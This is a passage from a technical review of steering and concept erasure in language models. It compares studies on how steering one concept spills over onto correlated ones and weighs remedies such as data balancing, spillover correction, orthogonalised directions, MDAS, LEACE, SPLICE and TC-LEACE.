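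Additivity is still useful because it makes steering more predictable. In the example with effects of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), suppose the effects also grow in proportion to the steering strength. Applying the positive feature at 4/3 of its original strength and the science feature at −2/3 then changes sentiment by 1 and leaves domain unchanged. This would not work with the two identical features, since any combination of them changes both concepts equally.

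Other features do interact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features with almost perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one left the model's answers to unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced those answers to placeholder text.

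## Do the findings hold beyond generated sentences and small models?

Mueller and colleagues found that steering with one feature usually changed several concepts, but they tested only four concepts, on sentences generated from a grammar, in models of 70 million and two billion parameters. Other researchers have steered larger models that were answering ordinary questions or discussing moral dilemmas. Their studies also used different concepts and steering methods from Mueller and colleagues, so the results can show whether side effects are common, but not whether a selectivity of 0.30 is typical.

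### Steering towards one value in answers to real questions

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, worked with 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange. They wanted a model's answers to emphasise one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or obligations to future generations. Their main steering directions are differences in means. For each value, they averaged the model's activations under a prompt with a persona that stresses the value, then subtracted the average under a neutral prompt.

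A judge model then compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and decided which put more emphasis on each value. Ties count as half a win. The scores are

target effect = share of comparisons that the steered answer wins on the target value

spillover = the same share, averaged over the other values

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

If steering changed only the target, the target effect would be above 50% and the spillover exactly 50%.

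On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 200 questions, the target effect was 55.2% and the spillover 49.4%, a net effect of 5.9 percentage points. These averages mainly show a weak effect on the target, although Pan and colleagues describe the spillover as substantial. In a test with 20 questions at the same strength, the target effect was 68% and the spillover 64%, which fits their description better. Spillover therefore seems to depend heavily on the questions.

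### The spillover correction

The four directions had cosines between 0.54 and 0.87 with one another. If two directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and cosine c, adding d₁ to an activation also moves it by c along d₂. To prevent this, one can subtract some of d₂:

v = (d₁ − c·d₂) / (1 − c²)

This vector moves the activation by exactly 1 along d₁ and by 0 along d₂. For any number of values, Pan and colleagues collect the cosines in a matrix G, write the requested amounts as a list w, and multiply the directions by the coefficients

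α = G⁻¹w

The correction needs no training. On the 200 questions it raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. It also helped with other models and topics, although the gains varied:

| Model | Questions | Net effect, uncorrected | Net effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, climate | 200 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, climate, 12 values | 50 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical ethics | 50 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
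| Qwen2.5-7B, climate | 50 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, climate | 100 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

(For the last row, an appendix gives 1.2 and 4.0 instead.)

Most of the gain in the first row came from a drop in spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. The target effect rose by only 1.6 points. The corrected answers thus put less emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did. This improves the net effect, but it would be a side effect under Mueller and colleagues' selectivity measure, which uses absolute changes. Some loss of emphasis may be unavoidable in answers of at most 256 tokens, because more space for justice leaves less for economics. But someone who wants the other values left alone would prefer a spillover of 49.4%.

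Human annotators confirmed only part of the result. In 240 comparisons, they chose the steered answer on the target value 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, they chose it 14% of the time with the correction and 12% without it. These rates don't show how often they preferred the unsteered answer, so we can't tell from them whether spillover dropped.

The corrected vector is also longer than the original, about 2.2 times as long for social justice when calculated from the published cosines. It is unclear whether Pan and colleagues shortened it before steering. If they did not, some of the gain could come from stronger steering. In the test with 20 questions, uncorrected steering had a net effect of 11.7 points at strength 45, compared with 10.4 for corrected steering at the usual strength of 26. However, corrected steering did better whenever both methods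 used the same nominal strength.

The mathematical guarantee covers only movement along the other steering directions, and a steering direction need not measure how much of a value the activation contains. In the 8B model, probes for the four values had cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the matching steering directions. A vector perpendicular to the steering direction for economics can therefore still change what a probe or a later layer detects about economics.

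A plain instruction to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from that of corrected steering. Combining the instruction with corrected steering at half strength had a net effect of 27.7 points on 100 of the questions.

### Why a rival vector is a better control than a random one

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tests whether a vector built for one ethical framework produces reasoning specific to that framework or just ethical reasoning in general. It compares Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each answer to a moral dilemma received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework.

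Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.2 and a random vector does not change it. The Kantian vector may still only make the model apply some ethical framework, because it comes from the difference between a prompt that asks for Kantian reasoning and one that asks for a plain decision. Comparing it with a random vector cannot rule this out, because a random vector has no such general effect. The utilitarian vector should have that effect, since it comes from the same kind of contrast. If it also raises the Kantian score by 0.2, the Kantian vector's effect on the score is not specific to Kantian reasoning.

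The competing-target test measures

specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

and averages this with the equivalent for utilitarianism. Averaging matters because one vector may just be stronger. A generally stronger Kantian vector would raise the Kantian figure and lower the utilitarian one, so the two errors largely cancel.

Xu and Sun treated a specificity of 1/12, or 0.083, as the smallest useful difference. In their main experiment, they tested three ways of building vectors at two positive strengths, and all six combinations fell below this margin in every model. For the main type of vector at the higher strength, specificity averaged 0.021 for Llama, 0.012 for OLMo and 0.001 for Qwen over 32 dilemmas. Prompting separated the frameworks far better, by 0.81 to 0.99 on the same scale.

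The geometry supports the same conclusion. The two vectors can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. The cosines between the two vectors were 0.85 to 0.90, so d accounts for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part also resembled the effect of a prompt to apply an unnamed ethical framework.

Some pairs of vectors produced identical answers. At the higher strength, this happened in 5% of cases for Llama, 8% for OLMo and 31% for Qwen. The Qwen figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of those cases neither vector changed the unsteered answer.

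Calling these vectors "interchangeable" is therefore fair at the strengths used in the main experiment, where they moved the scores very little, but less accurate for stronger steering. In OLMo, one pair reached a specificity of 0.12 without much loss of quality, and another reached 0.14 with a larger loss. Even then, both vectors in a pair lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian one lowering it more.

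Results were better for optimistic and pessimistic tone, the closest case to sentiment. Vectors for the two tones, built in the same way, had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural length, they reached specificities of 0.22 to 0.28, about 25% to 40% of what prompting achieved. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone.

This test measures something that selectivity in the four-concept experiment does not, because selectivity ignores other values of the same concept. It would not penalize a "positive" feature that made sentences more emotional in general and raised the scores for both positive and negative sentiment. Comparing the positive feature with the negative one would reveal this.

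### Other concepts as steering gets stronger

The direction of a side effect can depend on the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which every concept is a separate set of words. In that model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each word z by exp(α·M(z)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely the word is after the positive example texts than after the negative ones. As α increases, a word becomes more likely while its M is above the current average, and less likely once the average exceeds it.

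For example, suppose the next word has a 10% chance of belonging to science, 10% to news and 80% to fantasy, and M is 1, 0 and −1 for the three domains. Steering towards science with α = 1 raises science to 41% but also raises news to 15%. With α = 3, science reaches 93% and news falls to 5%. Whether the vector appears to promote or suppress news therefore depends on the steering strength used in the test.

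Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of words outside the target concept always peaks at a lower steering strength than that of words inside it. They also give a formula for the probability of other concepts whose words have neither the highest nor the lowest M. In the formula, this probability goes to zero under very strong steering, but the accompanying text says that it returns to its original level.

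Their experiments used 12 concepts, including joy, depression, mathematics and medicine, but the judge model only checked whether the target concept was present, so the theory's predictions about other concepts remain untested on whole texts. One of the judge's mistakes, however, revealed a side effect on sentiment. When they steered Gemma 3 1B weakly towards "evil", it produced words such as "sad" and "cold", which the judge counted as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge removed much of the resulting rise in the score for evil at weak steering.

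### Natural text and speech

For concepts close to sentiment and domain, most of the evidence from natural text is about reading concepts rather than steering them. For example, we cannot infer from Klein's probes for reviews and biographies, in models of seven and nine billion parameters, whether steering the opinion of the service would also change the opinion of the food. The comparison in which the SSAE scored lower than a probe on gender and profession in biographies also tested reading.

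Naowarat and colleagues also studied biographies, using BERT and labels for two genders and 28 professions. Their interference score is the error in predicting profession after the gender part of the activation is removed. To interpret it, we need both the error on the full activation and the error from always guessing the most common profession. For example, if these are 20% and 70%, an error of 22% after the removal means little interference, while 65% means that most of the information about profession was removed too.

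They then applied the same measures to HuBERT, a speech model, using speech sounds and speaker identity as the two concepts. Several methods found a part of the activation that contained information about the speech sounds but little about the speaker. Speaker identity was also separate from speech sounds, but no method could confine it to a small part of the activation that worked for new speakers. LEACE, a method for removing concepts, did well overall. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the data LEACE was fitted on, but some of the information remained in new data.

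Anyone can pronounce any speech sound, so these two concepts hardly overlap in meaning, which makes them more like sentiment and tense than ethical frameworks are. The result suggests that concepts can be separated well in natural data, at least for reading and removing them.

### When spillover may be correct

Two concepts can be correlated because they often occur in the same texts, or because they partly mean the same thing. Sentiment and tense are correlated only for the first reason, so a different selection of texts would remove the correlation. Almost any positive sentence is just as positive in the past tense, so it is an error if a tense vector changes the sentiment.

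Values, by contrast, can overlap in meaning, and choosing different texts won't remove the overlap. For example, an argument that today's emissions are unfair to people born in 2100 is about both justice and future generations. Pan and colleagues saw this overlap when they used personas in the prompt instead of steering. The social-justice persona raised emphasis on justice by 2.8 points on a ten-point scale and emphasis on future generations by 0.9. If steering towards justice also raises emphasis on future generations, that may be part of what the user asked for.

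Values can also overlap both in meaning and in the data. In the climate questions, the labels for equity, care, fair procedures and liberty had pairwise correlations of 0.46 to 0.64. These correlations alone are not enough to tell how much of the overlap comes from meaning and how much from the questions people happen to ask.

Pan and colleagues would let users decide which values should rise together. Someone who wants more of both justice and future generations can request both, and the correction then suppresses only the remaining values. This worked poorly for values with very similar directions. The directions for justice and future generations had a cosine of 0.87, and requesting equal amounts of both had a net effect of 15.5 points without the correction and 3.5 with it. Pan and colleagues suggest replacing G⁻¹ with (G + βI)⁻¹, where a larger β separates similar directions less strongly,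 but they have not tested whether this improves the answers.

Prompting is one way to judge how much separation is reasonable to expect. If a model cannot emphasise one concept without the other even when told to, the concepts may overlap in meaning. By this standard, Xu and Sun's result is a real failure of steering, because the same models separated the two frameworks almost completely when a prompt named the one to use, even though the frameworks share a vocabulary of moral reasons.

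In the four-concept experiment, overlap in meaning could explain some of the side effects between sentiment and domain, but hardly any of those on voice or tense. Naowarat and colleagues similarly note that their own measures cannot give good scores to concepts that are fundamentally entangled.

### Which sizes of model have been tested?

The effect of steering changes with model size. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to steer Pythia models towards particular answers to short factual prompts. Steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts in the model with 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 in the model with 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion. The smallest of these models is more than twice the size of the Pythia model in the four-concept experiment, so results from that model may be weak evidence about larger ones.

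It is less clear whether larger models keep concepts further apart. Pan and colleagues report that probe directions for the four values become more nearly perpendicular as models grow from one to eight billion parameters. However, they give two very different figures for the 3B model, one of which almost matches the 8B figure. The net steering effect was lower in the 8B model than in the 3B model, with or without the correction.

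| Study | Parameters of steered models | Concepts | Side effects measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | 70 million and 2 billion | Sentiment, domain, voice, tense | Every other concept |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Values | The other values |
| Xu and Sun | 7 to 9 billion | Ethical frameworks, tones | The rival framework or tone |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | 9 million to 8 billion | 12 traits and topics | General text prediction |
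| Billa | 160 million to 8 billion | Facts with short answers | 50 unrelated prompts |

None of these studies steered a model with more than nine billion parameters, and the largest model in the only study to measure effects on sentiment, domain, voice and tense together had two billion. Larger models can be steered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoder features to steer Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

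## What can be done to keep correlated concepts apart?

Steering a model towards positive sentiment can also push its text towards science. This may happen because sentiment and domain were correlated in the example texts, because the model's own directions for them overlap, or because later layers use sentiment to compute the domain. Most remedies address only one of these causes, and some make another worse.

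### Changing the data

In the linear toy model, balanced texts remove all the leakage from a difference in means, provided that the model's directions for the two concepts are perpendicular. One way to balance a dataset is to discard texts until all four combinations of sentiment and domain are equally common. The other is to keep every text and give the rare combinations more weight. Weighting amounts to calculating the sentiment difference separately for science texts and for other texts, then averaging the two:

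v = ½ [mean(positive science) − mean(negative science)] + ½ [mean(positive other) − mean(negative other)]

The domain is the same on both sides of each subtraction, so it cancels out.

Weighting texts gives a smaller random error in v than discarding them. Of 1,000 texts with a correlation of 0.9, only 25 belong to each of the two rare combinations, so discarding texts until all four combinations are the same size leaves 100. The random error in v then has a variance of 0.040σ² per dimension, compared with 0.021σ² for weighting. Nearly all of the error under weighting comes from the 50 rare texts.

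This error is usually worth accepting. With σ² = 0.1, the leakage ratio falls from 0.9 to about 0.02. But the error is random and affects every dimension. In a space of 512 dimensions, it adds up to a vector about half as long as the true one, and this error vector may contain some of an unlabelled concept.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove information about chest tubes from the activations for 19,237 chest X-rays. They estimated the direction for tubes separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Only 170 images showed a tube but no collapsed lung, and about 100 of these were available for each estimate, while the activations had 768 dimensions. On the images used to fit the method, a linear classifier could no longer detect tubes within either group (AUROC 0.48–0.50, where 0.5 is chance). On new images without a collapsed lung, it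 still reached 0.65.

If a combination is missing from the data, weighting cannot replace it. Without negative science texts, for example, one could estimate the sentiment direction from other subjects, but would have to assume that it is the same for science. Balancing also does not remove overlap inside the model, which is probably why Klein's probes for restaurant service still responded to opinions of the food.

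Balancing is unnecessary with pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. If two texts differ only in sentiment, subtracting their activations leaves 2a plus noise, however strongly sentiment and domain are correlated in the rest of the data. Mueller and colleagues' grammar could generate such pairs easily. It is harder to change only one concept in natural text, and in Klein's study only 86 pairs of restaurant reviews satisfied both judges.

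Images allow a cleaner test because researchers can add something to a picture without changing anything else. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, used 500 pairs of images with and without a watermark, such as the word "husky" over a picture of a cat. The watermarks lowered a classifier's accuracy, and the benchmark measured how much of this loss remained after removing the watermark's direction from the activations. A direction based on the differences within pairs left 4% of the loss in one case and 15% in another. A difference in means left 11% and 19%. The direction from a linear classifier trained on the same images without using the pairing left 39% and 69%.

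The same approach failed for blurred and noisy images. The difference in means left 91% of the loss for blur and 96% for noise, and the direction based on pair differences made accuracy worse than no steering. Most methods could still detect both kinds of damage perfectly. Steering probably failed because blur changes each image's activation differently, so no single direction can undo it.

### Fitting several concepts together

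Most methods learn a direction for one concept without checking how it affects the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests a method's effect on both the target concept and the others. It covers five types of entity, including cities, whose attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method claims to have found the part of the activation that holds a city's continent. The test runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces that part with its value from a text about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes correctly, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is

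Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Huang and colleagues also developed a method that trains for both goals. It extends Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for a subspace (a set of directions) by trying out replacements during training and adjusting the subspace until the model gives the desired answer. The original method rewards only changes to the target. The multi-task version, MDAS, adds a penalty for changing anything else:

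loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

These were the scores in 2024 for Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe (adversarially trained) | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

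Training on several attributes clearly helped, but the scores are less impressive than they look, because even an intervention that changed nothing would score about 50%. Its Iso would be 1 and its Cause would be 0 in the formula above. The sparse autoencoder scored no better than such an intervention.

Autoencoders have since scored higher on this kind of test, such as 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with random baselines, although that was for a different model.

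MDAS could change a city's language without changing its continent, but it could not change the language without changing the country, or the latitude without changing the longitude. The two pairs it failed to separate were difficult for all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. Separation also varied by layer, with Iso for the country attribute rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

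Applying MDAS to sentiment and domain would require knowing what the model should output after each replacement. This is easy if the answer is a single word such as "Asia", but there are many ways to make a paragraph more positive. The penalty also covers only the concepts on the list, so a subspace trained to leave domain and tense unchanged could still change politeness.

### Making directions perpendicular

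If two concepts have similar directions, one can push the directions apart. Erogullari and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss that they used to find the directions:

loss = fitting loss + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a unit vector for one concept's direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs of directions. If the directions are all perpendicular, CCᵀ equals the identity matrix I. For two directions with cosine c, the penalty is 2αc². A variant gives chosen pairs more weight to concentrate the penalty on those that overlap most.

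On the photographs of celebrities, the directions for all 40 attributes became almost perfectly perpendicular, and their average ability to detect the attributes hardly changed. It improved slightly with α between 0.0001 and 1. Much larger values made the directions perpendicular but nearly useless. Results also varied by attribute, with detection improving most for "pale skin" and getting worse for "young".

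The new directions also worked better for steering. Adding "necktie" to a portrait no longer added a moustache. In a more controlled test, Erogullari and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs. A timestamp appeared on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also placed a white box on half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction made the classifier much less accurate on photographs without timestamps. Removing the perpendicular one preserved this accuracy and made the classifier more reliable when every photograph had a timestamp.

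In the toy model, this should work when a and b are perpendicular but the texts are correlated. The differences in means are then proportional to a + ρb and b + ρa, and pushing these two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives exactly a and b.

If the texts are balanced but the model's own directions have a cosine of 0.6, the differences in means are already correct. Adding a to h = s·a + d·b raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged, even though a and b overlap, and later layers can read s and d separately. Pushing the directions apart turns the sentiment direction into a multiple of a − ⅓b. Steering with this new direction lowers domain by a third as much as it raises sentiment, a side effect that steering with a does not have.

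Perpendicular directions therefore do not guarantee separate effects. The effects depend on how later layers process the activation, and those layers can also combine the two concepts nonlinearly, whatever the angle between their directions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared angles with actual side effects. They removed one attribute's direction at a time from the activations of an image model, then measured how much worse a classifier became at telling whether the person was male. They tested this only on photographs without the removed attribute, where the removal should make no difference. These are the averages over 39 attributes:

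| Method for finding directions | Highest cosine with another attribute | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| AurA on autoencoder features | 1.00 | 0.01 |

(AurA gives each entry of the activation a weight according to how well it detects the attribute by itself.)

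In the first three rows, more similar directions do more damage, but the last two rows don't fit this pattern. The smallest loss came from directions that were practically identical for some attributes. Identical directions cannot each remove a different attribute, so the classifier probably made little use of the direction they shared. A method that removed nothing would also cause no damage. The comparison shows that angles are a poor measure of side effects, but it doesn't test the penalty from Erogullari and colleagues, which none of these methods used.

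### Splitting a steering vector

The remedies so far require someone to name the unwanted concept. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead start with a steering vector and look for whatever it contains. In one of their experiments, the vector was the difference in means between medical research questions with their answers (PubMedQA) and ordinary instructions with responses (Alpaca). Their procedure has four steps:

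1. Match the activation of each token in the medical texts with the most similar activation from the ordinary texts, and subtract. Matching should cancel much of what comes from the token itself and leave more of the difference in context.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 16 features of which about four are active at a time.
3. Steer a model with each feature's direction, and have a language model describe what changed.
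4. Keep the directions that are relevant, match their descriptions and do not duplicate one another.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the medical vector contained separate directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To test whether these were purer than the original, researchers had a language model name the main change that each direction caused in answers to 128 general instructions. The names were more alike for the new directions. Across two models and two layers, the average cosine between the names' text embeddings was 0.33 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors.

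The autoencoder may not be necessary. Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, and it scored higher than the autoencoder in three of the four settings. The filtering in the last step also explains part of the improvement. The autoencoder's main advantage was that it found more and finer concepts when it had more features.

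The more consistent changes do not show that the method separates the concepts, because the experiment did not measure whether steering towards treatment or disease, which are closely related, also increased the other or changed the sentiment. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that their directions have distinguishable effects but need not be perpendicular, that the decomposition is not unique, and that it misses some concepts. Language models made nearly all the judgements, without human labels to check them. Like the SSAE, the method cannot separate concepts that always vary together. For example, it could not separate medical content from formality if every medical text were formal and every ordinary one informal.

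### Cancelling side effects

Impure features can still be useful in combination. In the earlier example, the positive and science features had effects of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) on sentiment and domain. To find the strengths x and y at which the two features together change only sentiment, one solves

x + 0.5y = 1

0.5x + y = 0

which gives x = 4/3 and y = −2/3. The science feature, used in reverse, cancels the domain effect of the positive feature.

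For more concepts, let E be the matrix of measured effects, with one row per feature and one column per concept. If t lists the desired changes, the strengths are

α = (Eᵀ)⁻¹ t

If there are more features than concepts, many solutions exist, and we can choose the one with the smallest strengths. This may be an advantage of autoencoders that split a concept over several features.

The main evidence that this could work is that Mueller and colleagues measured near-perfect additivity. Pan and colleagues' spillover correction uses the same algebra and improved steering, but the matrix it inverts contains cosines between directions rather than measured effects.

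When features have similar effects, the solution is more sensitive to measurement error. If the effects are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the strengths become 5.3 and −4.7, so the two interventions mostly cancel out. If the positive feature's effect on domain is actually 0.95 rather than 0.9, domain changes by 0.26 instead of 0. The same error in the first example would change it by only 0.07. Strengths this large may also lie outside the range in which effects add up. The matrix can only cancel side effects that someone has measured.

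### Erasing a concept

Researchers sometimes remove a concept from a model's representations, either to keep a classifier from using it or to find out whether the model relies on it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced LEACE, the standard linear method, and proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same for all of the concept's values. Removing sentiment therefore requires making the average activation the same for positive and negative texts.

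LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that is correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. A common shortcut is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the steering vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to LEACE if activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. When concepts are correlated, activations generally don't meet the second condition.

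Correlation causes a more serious problem, because the difference in means for sentiment also contains some domain. In the toy model without noise, the covariance between the activation and sentiment is a + ρb, and LEACE subtracts s times this vector:

s·a + d·b − s(a + ρb) = (d − ρs)·b

No sentiment direction is left, but the domain value now depends on sentiment. The table gives the resulting (sentiment, domain) coordinates for ρ = 0.9, and for two alternatives.

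| Text | Share | Original | LEACE | SPLICE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive science | 47.5% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.9, 1) |
| Negative science | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.9) | (9, 10) | (0.9, 1) |
| Positive other | 2.5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.9) | (−9, −10) | (−0.9, −1) |
| Negative other | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.1) | (−0.47, −0.53) | (−0.9, −1) |

After LEACE, positive and negative texts have the same average, as intended. But the gap in domain between the two common groups has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, so a little noise would hide it. Anyone who knows that a text is about science can also still tell its sentiment, because positive science texts have a value of 0.1 and negative ones 1.9.

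*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a method called SPLICE. SPLICE makes sentiment undetectable to linear classifiers in the same sense, but leaves the covariance between the activation and a second concept, here domain, unchanged. In the toy example, it can do this only by moving the rare texts a long way, from (−1, 1) to (9, 10). Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort activations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

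They tested it on the final layers of three Llama models, which completed sentences about people in various professions. The aim was to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while keeping facts, such as waitresses being women. A one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. After LEACE or SPLICE, the factor was 0.8 to 0.9, close to the ideal of 1. For the factual score, the results differed:

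| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

With SPLICE, the use of factual information fell by about 30% in Llama 3 8B, although Holstege and colleagues describe the method as preserving or increasing it. In the other two models it rose by more than half, which is also a side effect if the aim is to change only the stereotype.

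SPLICE has no advantage over LEACE if one trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that the classifier makes the same predictions after either method, because both delete the same direction. With regularisation, SPLICE did better in tests on biographies and toxic comments, especially when the correlation was strong.

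He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. If two yes-or-no concepts are correlated, any edit that hides one from linear classifiers both overall and within each value of the other must also remove all linear information about the other from the average activations. Their method, TC-LEACE, hides a concept only within each value of the other. For example, it removes sentiment differences among science texts and among other texts, and leaves domain intact. In the toy example, it replaces each text's sentiment with the average for its domain. One can still guess sentiment with 95% accuracy, but only because domain predicts it.

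In the chest X-rays, where tubes and collapsed lungs were strongly correlated, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73, while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.87. After either method, nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tubes within the two groups of patients, with an AUROC of about 0.77. Among 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE was clearly better only for the third with the strongest correlations. It was slightly worse for the third with the weakest correlations, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

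### Which remedy to use

When both concepts are labeled and every combination has at least some texts, weighting is the natural first step, because it takes little work and shows where the overlap comes from. If the two directions become nearly perpendicular after weighting, most of the overlap came from the data, and the weighted directions should be good enough. If they still overlap, forcing them to be perpendicular is risky. It is safer to measure how each direction affects the output and cancel the side effects or, if the desired outputs are known, to train on interventions as MDAS does.

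If the data lacks a combination of concepts, the best option is to write or generate pairs of examples that differ in only one concept. An alternative is to make the concepts' directions perpendicular, if there is reason to think the model stores the concepts separately. This is more plausible for sentiment and tense than for food and service. If nobody knows which concepts a steering vector has picked up, splitting it can suggest candidates, which then need labels and a proper test. Concepts that several methods fail to separate, such as a city's country and language, may not be worth separating.

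LEACE is the appropriate erasure method if linear classifiers should not be able to infer sentiment at all, even from the domain. TC-LEACE is better for finding out whether a model uses sentiment itself, because a drop in performance after LEACE could be due to the loss of domain information. SPLICE is worth trying if the rest of the model stays fixed and the edit is at the final layer.
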